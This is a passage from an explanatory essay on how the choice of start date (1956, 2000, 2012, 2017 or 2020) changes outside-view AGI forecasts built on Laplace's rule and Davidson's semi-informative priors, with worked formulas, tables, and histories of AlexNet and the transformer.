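# Dating the Start of the Deep Learning Era in AGI Forecasts: 2012, 2017 or 2020

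## How a start date enters a forecast of AGI

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson's study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by modelling how it might come about, for instance by estimating how much computation it would take and when someone could afford it. Others take an outside view, reasoning from track records and comparable cases instead of engineering details. The simplest outside-view forecast uses only the fact that people have tried to build AGI for a certain number of years without succeeding.

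The number of years depends on where the count begins. The usual choice is 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. But the methods of 1956 have little in common with today's, so a forecaster might prefer to start counting when current methods took over. There are three obvious candidates for that date. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2020 OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 and published "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. A later start means fewer failures to count, which raises the estimated chance of success soon by an amount that can be calculated with a method from the eighteenth century.

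### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what chance someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the n days so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100% whether n is three or three million, which is far too confident.

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance p of failing to rise each day, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the sun rises n days in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n+1), and the same average for n + 1 days is 1/(n+2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n+1)/(n+2), the chance that the sun rises tomorrow given that it has risen on all n days so far. The chance that it fails to rise, which has never happened before, is therefore 1/(n+2). Adding one imaginary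 sunrise and one imaginary failure to the n real sunrises, then taking the fraction of failures, gives the same result.

Davidson applies Laplace's rule to AGI by counting years without AGI instead of sunrises. There were 64 such years from 1956 to the end of 2020, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. The chance of no AGI in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 0.80. The rule therefore gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

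Davidson rejects this number and has two objections to Laplace's rule, which produces it. The first is that the rule is far too optimistic at the start. Applied in 1956, when the field had no failures on record, it gives a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew that in 1956. The rule's estimates also remain too high for some time, because they take only past failures as grounds for doubt, and there was good reason for doubt before anyone had failed.

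His other complaint is that the forecast changes with the length of a trial, even when nothing about AGI has changed. With one-year trials, the chance of success within the first ten years is 91%. It drops to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

### Davidson's four inputs

His remedy keeps the structure of Laplace's rule and lets the forecaster set four things that Laplace had fixed.

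The start date, which Davidson calls the regime start-time, is the date from which failures to develop AGI count as evidence. Anyone who picks a start date is claiming that earlier failures have very little bearing on later success. The period that follows is a regime, in which each trial, or unit of effort, has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson mostly uses calendar years as trials, though he also runs the calculation with trials defined by research effort and by computing power.

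The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial of the regime. In Laplace's rule it is 1/2. The estimate falls as failures accumulate, and it falls faster when the number of virtual successes is smaller. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n/v).

The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly years of failure lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years of failure follow. The estimate falls to 1/150 if v is 1 and to 1/600 if v is 0.1. Davidson finds the second drop much too steep, since fifty failures are no great surprise to someone who expected a 1/100 chance each year. If v is 10, even a hundred failures lower the estimate only to 1/110, which he finds too small a change. He prefers values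 between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. The choice within that range has a fairly small effect on the forecast. Lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4% at a first-trial probability of 1/100, and from 4.2% to 3.6% at 1/300.

The first-trial probability matters a good deal more, because reasonable people can differ about it by a factor of ten or more. Davidson estimates it from four groups of comparable cases:

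- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that such a list leaves out the failures, he puts the chance of success within a century at 25%, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50.
- Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If each had a first-trial probability much above 1/100, the world should expect an implausible number of them every decade.
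- Past inventions that transformed work and society. These are so rare that he derives an upper limit of 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures. An open one has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of falling in any given year.

He describes all four arguments as fairly weak. The data are best for the conjectures, which he thinks resemble AGI the least. Taking the arguments together, he settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. Another reason to stay below about 1/100 is that a forecaster should leave some room for AGI being impossible, and a high first-trial probability makes every failed year count heavily in favour of impossibility. Someone who started in 1956 with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise a first-trial probability of 1/10, would have raised that chance to 67% by 2020, which seems an overreaction to 64 years of trying.

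### The formula

With one virtual success the whole calculation reduces to a short formula. Let the first-trial probability be 1/N, and let there be n failures so far. The next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N + n), so it fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it fails, the record stands at n + 1 failures, and the trial after it fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1). The chance that the next m trials all fail is therefore

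(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1).

Each denominator cancels against the numerator that follows it, and what survives is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within the next m trials:

**m / (N − 1 + n + m)**

Putting in 64 failures and the sixteen years to 2036 reproduces the figures that Davidson prints.

| First-trial probability | m / (N − 1 + n + m) | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
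|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 16/81 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 16/129 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 16/379 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 16/1079 | 1.5% |

Readers who come to this work through Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise clear summary from a research group that studies trends in AI, should watch for a slip. It gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. The best guess is 1/300, and 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it. The difference is not small. A first-trial probability of 4%, or 1/25, would put the chance by 2036 at 16/104, about 15%. (Davidson's own overall figure is 8%, because he averages over several kinds of trial and gives some weight to impossibility.)

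N − 1 is the number of trials after which the chance of having succeeded, judged at the outset, reaches one half. If each trial is a year, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a median wait of 299 years. This also answers the complaint about units. Switching from years to months multiplies n and m by twelve, and a forecaster who still expects the same median wait also multiplies N − 1 by twelve, so the twelves cancel and the forecast stays the same. Under Laplace's rule, the forecast depends on the unit because the rule sets N − 1 to one trial, however long a trial is.

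The start date enters the formula only through n, and how much it matters depends on how large n is relative to N. One of the alternative start dates Davidson tries is 2000, which cuts the number of failures from 64 to 20. Under Laplace's rule, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance rises from 8.9% to 12%, and with 1/300 it rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Someone who already expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, so leaving those decades out barely changes their forecast.

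A second consequence, which causes more trouble for anyone who wants to move the start date, is that N and n appear in the formula only as a sum. Davidson gives the example of one observer who began at 1/10 and has seen ten failures, and another who began at 1/20 and has seen none. Both now put the next trial at 1/20, and both will respond to further failures in the same way. So a forecaster who moves the start date forward by twenty years and also adds twenty to N has changed nothing. Moving the date forward raises the forecast only if the first-trial probability does not fall far enough to cancel the move. A forecaster who changes the start date therefore also has to choose a first-trial probability for the new regime, and the one that suited 1956 may not suit it.

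### A rule without a unit of time

Forecasters who would rather not choose a first-trial probability can use a version of Laplace's rule that needs only the length of time without success, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022) offer in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. They use an example to show that the original rule's answer depends on how that time is divided into trials. Two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the chance that the next ten years will also pass without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. As the decade is divided into more and more trials, the answer approaches 1/2, which is the value Sevilla and Erdil recommend.

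The general case follows from the formula above. Let T be the number of years without success and t the number of years ahead, and cut every year into k trials. Laplace's rule has N = 2, so the chance of success is kt / (1 + kT + kt). As k grows, the 1 in the denominator stops mattering, and the result approaches

**t / (T + t)**

With T = 64 and t = 16, this gives 16/80, or 20%. The yearly version of Laplace's rule gives the same result to the nearest percent.

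The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached the same expression in 1993 by a different argument. Under his formula, as stated in *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), something that has lasted a given time will last at least Y times as long again with probability 1/(1+Y). Setting Y = t/T gives a probability of T/(T + t) that a run of T years without AGI continues for at least t more years, and t/(T + t) that it ends sooner. Gott argued from what he called the Copernican principle. An observer has no reason to think the present is a special moment in the life of the thing observed, so the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between that thing's beginning and end.

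Caves, a physicist, thinks this argument fails once the observer knows the thing's age, which is when the argument would become useful. Half of all things now in progress have more time ahead of them than behind, and this applies to a thing whose age is unknown. An observer who knows the age should start with prior beliefs about how long such things last, rule out the durations already exceeded, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The Copernican principle adds nothing to that calculation. Caves still considers Gott's formula appropriate, but only when the thing in question has no identifiable time scale.

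Two of the cases he discusses illustrate this. In 1996 Gott applied the formula to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. It gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, whereas assuming they were as good as any other team gives 26%. They won in 2005. The other case comes from Caves's earlier critique, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The formula gave Gott, then aged 46, a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

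Davidson's groups of comparable cases imply that AGI, like a human life, has a rough timescale that people can know in advance, in this case decades to centuries. In the formula m/(N − 1 + n + m), which gives the chance of AGI in the next m years after n years without it, that scale is N − 1. Setting it to zero gives the time-invariant rule, which assumes no known scale. The two rules give nearly the same answer when n is many times N, but very different answers shortly after a start date. Five years into a new regime, the time-invariant rule puts the chance of AGI in the following ten years at 10/15, or 67%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 (N = 300), the chance is 10/314, or about 3%.

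The time-invariant rule removes the dependence on units but not the early optimism. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the observed period is much shorter than the forecast period, and they expect it to do worst when prior knowledge suggests a long wait but observations have only just begun. An AGI forecast with a recent start date is close to this last case.

Davidson has the same worry about the Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve that in one version is the continuous form of Laplace's rule. Under this distribution, the chance of success in the second year, after one year of failure, would equal the chance of success in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had used a Pareto distribution well before him, according to *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They used it to predict when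 people would have a clear idea of how much work remained before AGI, a more modest target than predicting its arrival. They compared that point to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway.

### The constant chance per trial

All of these rules assume that every trial within a regime has the same chance of success, as with rolls of a die. Inventions generally don't work that way. If researchers build AGI, they will do it in stages that depend on one another, and they could not have built it in 1957 even with extraordinary luck. The chance of success in a given year should start near zero and rise as researchers complete the stages.

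Davidson concedes that the assumption is unrealistic. His main reply is that his results depend less on the form of the model than on its inputs, which are how hard AGI looked beforehand, how strongly failure should count, and how much effort lies ahead. To test this, he built models in which AGI requires solving several independent parts, and set them to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years as the simple model. The simple model gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, a model with two parts gives 5.4%, and one with a hundred parts gives 6.9%. He also simulated a version in which the parts have to be solved in order. The models' estimates differ widely for the first years but are within a factor of two of each other after 20 to 50 years of work. They converge because none of the models includes information about how many parts remain, so after several decades each leaves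 open the possibility that only one is left.

This argument is a decent defence of a count that starts in 1956, although Davidson himself calls it inconclusive. It is weaker for a late start, because a regime that began in 2012 is 14 years old in 2026 and one that began in 2020 is six, so both are still in the stretch where the models give different forecasts. The slow early stages may already have been over when the regime began, but that is a judgement about how far the work has come, which the method was supposed to avoid. Such judgements can also lower the forecast. If a forecaster is confident that three independent parts are all still unsolved after 64 years, the 20% from Laplace's rule falls to 0.8%.

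Another of Davidson's replies is to move the start date. If the field had no chance of success in its first ten years, he suggests, the regime could begin in 1966. He admits that this is crude, since the chance would have risen gradually, not all at once. Under this approach, the start date can mark when success first became possible, which may be later than when people began to try.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

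The formula applies only if every trial so far has failed, so everything that follows assumes that AGI, by Davidson's definition, had not arrived by December 2026.

Some prominent people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), who quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took them mostly as marketing. Brockman said elsewhere that he thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the meaning of the term has slipped since it left the technical literature.

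Davidson's definition is demanding. It covers virtually any cognitive task, compares programs with any human, not just the average one, and includes a condition on cost, though it allows a collection of separate systems to qualify together. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments for itself. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps, but even a difficult test like this covers only a small part of the definition. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) settled on "proto-AGI", arguing that the public evidence did not yet show open-ended invention or superiority at most economically valuable work.

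Anyone who agrees with Brockman and Huang that AGI already exists has nothing left to forecast. For everyone else, counting from 1956 gives 70 years without AGI by the end of 2026.

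## What a date must satisfy to begin a new regime

Davidson requires that failure before the start date provide very little evidence about success after it. A famous breakthrough is neither necessary nor sufficient for a year to meet this requirement.

Failure to build AGI is evidence only if it was more likely on some views than on others. A forecaster might give equal probability to an optimistic view, on which a year of work has a 1/50 chance of producing AGI, and a pessimistic view, on which the chance is 1/1000. The probability of twenty years without AGI is 67% on the optimistic view and 98% on the pessimistic one, so twenty years of failure should raise the forecaster's probability for the pessimistic view from 50% to about 59%. But if researchers in those years lacked a tool necessary for building AGI, failure was certain on both views, and the probabilities should stay equal. A year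 in which nobody tries is the extreme case, and according to a note in Open Philanthropy's original edition of Davidson's report, such a year contains no trial.

Old failures would also be uninformative if the difficulty of building AGI with new methods were unrelated to the difficulty of building it with old ones. That is harder to believe, because some of the difficulty comes from the goal, which hasn't changed.

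### Faster progress, new methods and uninformative failure

People who argue for a new start date often conflate three claims: that progress sped up, that the method changed, and that earlier failure stopped being informative. Only the third justifies restarting the count of failures, and the other two call for different calculations. In one example, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, restarting the count in 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%.

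If progress sped up in 2000, each later year should count for more than each earlier one, say as two trials instead of one. The 44 failures up to 2000 still count, the 20 years since then become 40 failures, and the 16 years ahead become 32 trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 32/(99 + 84 + 32), or about 15%, which is higher than the chance under a restart. The speed-up raises the chance for a different reason than a restart does, because it adds trials to the years ahead. It also doubles the weight of the failures since 2000, which a restart leaves unchanged.

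If the method changed in 2000, the earlier failures are weaker evidence that AGI is hard to build, but they probably still count for something. When someone fails for an hour to open a safe and then gets better tools, the old tools may be partly to blame, but the failure is still some evidence that the safe is hard to open. Counting each year before 2000 as half a failure reduces 44 failures to 22 and puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 10%.

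Earlier failure can also stop being informative even when the pace and methods of research stay the same. Davidson considers 2000 as a start date because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. If AGI needs that much, earlier researchers could not have succeeded, even with the same methods and pace as later ones.

### Davidson's five dates

Davidson compares five start dates, treating each calendar year as a trial. The percentages below are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, assuming it has not arrived by the end of 2020, for four first-trial probabilities.

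| Start date | Reason for choosing it | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People have tried to automate parts of their work since society began | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | AI became a research field | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
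| 2000 | Brain-level computing power became affordable | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

Moving the start date back can change the forecast far more than moving it forward, because the number of failures can grow without limit but cannot fall below zero. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the probability of AGI by 2036 is at most 16/115, or 14%, which is the result if the regime began on the last day of 2020. With 1/300, the maximum is 5.1%. An early enough date pushes the forecast towards zero whatever the first-trial probability, and with a start in 5000 BC all four columns show about 0.2%.

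### Why ancient years count for less

Davidson considers the figures for a 5000 BC start date misleading. They count every year since then as an equal trial. Epoch AI points out that this implies people in any ancient year were as likely to build AGI as people are today. Technological progress is faster now by every measure Davidson knows of, even though earlier generations may have made the easiest discoveries.

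To address this, he weights each year so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 168 trials when weighted by world population, 220 when weighted by the growth of the world economy, and 139 when weighted by technological progress in leading countries. He measures that progress by growth in French income per person, because France has usable data and stood near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He expects this measure to understate ancient progress, which often raised population rather than income per person.

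With a first-trial probability of 1/100, these weights raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.22% to between 4.0% and 5.0%. At 1/300, the range is 2.7% to 3.1%, compared with 4.2% for a count that begins in 1956. The very low numbers in the top row of the table therefore came almost entirely from assuming a constant yearly chance. That assumption may be acceptable over a few decades, but over millennia it produced a forecast about twenty times too low by Davidson's own estimate.

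A start date is one way to weight years by their relevance. A forecaster who starts in 1956 gives every earlier year a weight of zero and every later year a weight of one. Relevance seldom changes that abruptly, so anyone who proposes a start date needs a reason for the weights to jump rather than rise gradually. Years after 1956 may also deserve different weights. If 1700 deserves only a fraction of the weight of 1960, then 1960 may deserve only a fraction of the weight of 2020.

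A forecaster can also keep the 1956 start and account for earlier failures by lowering the first-trial probability. Starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and counting 139 failed trials before 1956, gives the same forecast as starting in 1956 with one of 1/239.

### Four tests for a start date

Davidson offers no checklist, but his definition and his treatment of ancient years suggest four tests:

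1. Earlier attempts lacked something necessary. If they did, they would have failed however easy or hard AGI is, and their failure says little about it.
2. Later work continues in the same line. The formula carries the regime's chance per trial forward into the years ahead. If researchers changed course soon after the date, the argument for restarting the count applies again at the change.
3. The growth of inputs, such as researchers and computing power, changed at the date. While inputs grow at a steady percentage rate, each year adds the same proportion to the effort so far, and treating years as equal trials is reasonable. A break in the growth rate ends that. By itself, though, such a break is an argument for reweighting years, not for discarding them.
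4. Someone could state the date without referring to later success. "The year a machine of a given power first cost $1 billion" qualifies. "The year researchers found the approach that worked" does not, and it invites the charge of hindsight.

#### 1956

Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind*, a history of the field's origins, calls AI a constant of human thought that was nevertheless impossible until the invention of the digital computer. But this argument supports a start date of 1945 rather than 1956. If the lack of a computer excuses the failures of 1930, the lack of a powerful one may also excuse those of 1960. Hertog, writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, notes that the few hundred computers in the world in 1956 together had a fraction of the processing power of one smartphone.

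Later work continued the goal of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop but not its methods. The workshop's proposal aimed at machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, a description that still fits AGI research. *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of computing, describes how AI absorbed existing streams of research, including neural networks, which already belonged to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The field's leaders then defined AI around the logical manipulation of symbols and pushed neural networks to the margins. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers cited work on neural networks much less often than symbolic work. The column calls today's reliance on neural networks "a profound break" with the approaches behind earlier waves of enthusiasm. The research that led to current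 systems therefore started before 1956 and spent decades outside the mainstream of the field supposedly founded that year.

Inputs changed, but not in a single year. Davidson notes there were no AI researchers before 1940. John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth workshop, and Marvin Minsky, who attended it, set up what became the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958. Stanford's laboratory got a permanent home in 1966. By the early 1970s broken promises had made government funders wary, so effort within the regime was uneven too.

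Someone at the time could have written down the date of the 1956 workshop, and McCarthy had already coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his 1955 proposal, but the workshop's importance was much less obvious. Months earlier, Herbert Simon had told his students that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. He meant Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic, which they had so far simulated on paper. Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers, had counted existing machines as thinking ones in 1949. AI was also only one of several names for the field. A 1958 symposium that stimulated British research was called "Mechanization of Thought Processes". McCarthy's name lasted, although the workshop did not come close to building the machine he had in mind, as Hertog recounts.

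1956 is therefore partly a retrospective choice, because people start the count there knowing that the field named at that year's workshop survived and grew. Davidson treats AI in 1956 as a serious scientific field, but acknowledges that a critic might call it a nascent branch of computer science that could have turned out to be a fad. The hindsight is fairly mild, since people learned afterwards that the field would last, not that it would succeed. It also has little effect on the calculation. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting in 1945 instead lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 8.9% to 8.4%.

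#### 2000

The case for 2000 rests almost entirely on the claim that earlier attempts lacked enough computing power. Davidson picks the first year in which $1 billion would buy machines performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a colleague's median estimate of what it takes to match the brain. This choice depends on an assumption about what AGI requires, which an outside-view forecast is supposed to avoid. The fact that $1 billion could buy that much computing power also doesn't mean that anyone spent it. Twenty years later, by Davidson's figures, the largest training run cost about $4.6 million. Most researchers working just after 2000 therefore still lacked the computing power that earlier attempts are said to have lacked.

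Researchers did not change direction in 2000 either. An introductory AI course at Oxford that year, quoted in Communications of the ACM, ended its first lecture by naming search and knowledge representation as two important ingredients of the subject. These were the concerns of symbolic AI, and the field had not yet turned to neural networks. A regime that begins in 2000 therefore includes a large change of method early on.

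The growth figures Davidson collects show no sign of a break in 2000. Peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over the two decades to 2019, according to one source, and AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, according to another. The sharp change he reports came between 2012 and 2018, when spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years.

An advantage of 2000 is that it doesn't depend on later success. Someone in 1980 could have predicted the approximate year from an estimate of the brain's computing power and a chart of falling prices, and the date would have held even if AI had made no progress afterwards.

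Neither date clearly meets the criteria, so it makes sense to divide the weight between them. In his central estimate, Davidson assigns 85% to a 1956 start and 15% to a late start. In his high-end estimate, he assigns 80% to a late start.

### Choosing a first-trial probability for the new regime

Davidson's table uses the same first-trial probability for start dates spanning seven thousand years, but a new regime needs its own first-trial probability. His preferred range for this probability draws most heavily on the record of whole scientific fields, which suits a field starting almost from nothing. A regime that begins in 2000 starts with trained researchers, working computers and more than four decades of results.

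If someone started with a first-trial probability of 1/100 in 1956, 44 failures would have lowered their estimate to 1/144 by 2000. Restarting in 2000 at this break-even figure gives the same 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036 as not restarting, while restarting at 1/300 lowers the chance to 4.8%. The new date raises the forecast only if there is a case for a first-trial probability above 1/144.

Epoch AI counts the choice of comparable cases among the most important parts of the framework. A new approach within an old field is not a new field, so its chances of success should be judged by the record of other new approaches. In AI that record is discouraging. According to Communications of the ACM, even insiders' histories present the field as a set of techniques that have risen and fallen in credibility.

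In 1956, Logic Theorist would have seemed to mark a good start date. It depended on programmable computers, which earlier logicians had lacked, and at Dartmouth Newell claimed to have solved many of the problems that others were still considering. Its techniques worked surprisingly well on textbook theorems in logic, but disappointed when Newell and Simon extended them to other problems in its successor, the General Problem Solver.

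A reader who commented on Epoch AI's summary raises a more basic objection, that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. A late start makes this worse, since no one can distinguish the first attempt at AGI in 2001 from the last attempt in 2000. The forecaster can avoid the problem by estimating the median wait as it would have looked from 2000, given what researchers already had, and asking whether it was shorter than the 143 years that the old count implied.

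## AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3 as candidate start dates

All three recent candidates belong to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the network's parameters) until the outputs fit a set of examples. GPT-3 is a transformer, and transformers are deep neural networks, so each later date marks a narrower part of deep learning than the one before. A forecaster who starts in 2012 sets aside the years before deep learning took over. One who starts in 2017 or 2020 must also claim that several years of failure with deep learning are very weak evidence about whether it will succeed later.

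### 2012: AlexNet

AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, such as leopard and mite. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 round of an annual contest that used part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs. The main measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The team achieved this by averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network had an error rate of about 18.2%, which would still have won by about eight points.

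The basic network had 60 million parameters in eight layers. Five of the layers were convolutional: each unit takes its input from a small area of the image, and units in different places share the same parameters, so a network that learns to detect an edge or a patch of colour in one place can find it anywhere in the picture. Training on 1.2 million images took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors (GPUs) with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one GPU, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of it on each.

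Most of the techniques in AlexNet were decades old. In the 1980s several research groups had discovered that they could train layered networks with backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how the error depends on each parameter. Convolutional networks date from the same decade, and Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories developed them to read handwritten digits. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used some newer techniques. Their units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and a small test network with such units reached a given error rate six times faster than one with the older kind. The researchers also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step to keep the network from depending too heavily on particular combinations of units.

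Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that the networks of the 1980s disappointed because deep networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". They describe ImageNet as the essential missing ingredient.

This explanation is the best argument for a start date near 2012. If neural networks could not have worked without data and computing power that nobody had, their failure in 1990 is no evidence of how hard AGI is to build. But symbolic AI researchers did not fail for lack of labelled images. To discount their record too, a forecaster must assume that symbolic methods could never have produced AGI.

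Later work has continued in the same line. Computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two, and by 2015 better hardware and deeper networks had cut the error rate by another factor of three. Today's language models are deep networks too, and even people who expect language models to fall short tend to expect deep learning to play a part. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives two examples. LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning without being language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. A regime that began with deep learning could therefore outlast language models.

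A serious objection to a 2012 start date is that the shortage of computing power did not end that year. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they still had "many orders of magnitude to go" to match the part of the human visual system that recognises objects. If the failures of 1990 don't count because researchers had too little computing power, those of 2013 probably shouldn't either, and the count should start later. AlexNet's narrowness is a less serious objection. It could only classify images, and someone could hardly have built AGI in 2013, but a start date depends on the failures before it and not on the breakthrough.

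*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of the deep learning era to 2010, two years before AlexNet, because earlier systems already had the features that made AlexNet famous. Researchers were training convolutional networks on GPUs by 2006. In 2009 one team used GPUs to train a network of 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had, and in 2010 another team built networks about as deep as AlexNet. Big improvements over earlier results were not rare either, and a deep network had already beaten every conventional competitor in a traffic sign recognition contest. Speech recognition specialists accepted deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's success.

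Sevilla and colleagues also estimated the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) of 123 milestone systems. It doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months afterwards. No other candidate date is close to such a clear break in an input to AI progress. But the break is a change in the growth rate, with no jump in compute, and the figures hardly differ if the later period begins in 2012. They therefore support a start around the beginning of the 2010s, but not AlexNet specifically.

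Someone could define a start date by this change of slope alone, without considering what the systems later achieved. That would still involve a little hindsight, because Sevilla and colleagues chose their milestones partly by citations and historical importance. Choosing AlexNet as the marker involves more hindsight, since people remember the ImageNet contest rather than the traffic-sign contest largely because of what the field did next.

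### 2017: the transformer

Before 2017, the leading systems for processing language were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updates an internal summary of the sentence so far, so it can't compute the update for the fiftieth word until it has finished the one for the forty-ninth. GPUs are fast because they do many calculations at once, so a recurrent network leaves much of their capacity idle.

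Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and relied on attention, a mechanism that connects every word directly to every other word. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it multiplies that word's query by the key of every word in the sentence, which gives each of them a relevance score. It scales the scores down to a workable range, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and each key has d numbers, the whole operation is

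**softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Within a layer, no word's update depends on another's, so a GPU can compute all of them at the same time. A sentence of n words takes n successive steps in a recurrent layer and a fixed number in an attention layer. The price is that the number of comparisons grows with n², which makes very long texts expensive.

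Translation systems used attention before the transformer. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, from 2015, reports that adding attention to a recurrent system raised its English-to-German score by 2.8 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Vaswani and colleagues believed the transformer was the first such system to use attention without recurrence or convolution.

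"Attention Is All You Need" compared two sizes of transformer, the larger trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, with the best existing translation systems. Some of those systems were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained models.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training compute (operations) | English–French BLEU | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
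| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

For French, the larger transformer beat the best ensemble with about a fiftieth of the computation. Against single models, which is a fairer comparison, it needed about a fifth of its rival's computation for French. For German, it needed slightly more than its rival but scored 2.4 points higher. A year later, *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) spread the training of a large transformer over 16 machines and reached a score of 29.3 for German after 85 minutes.

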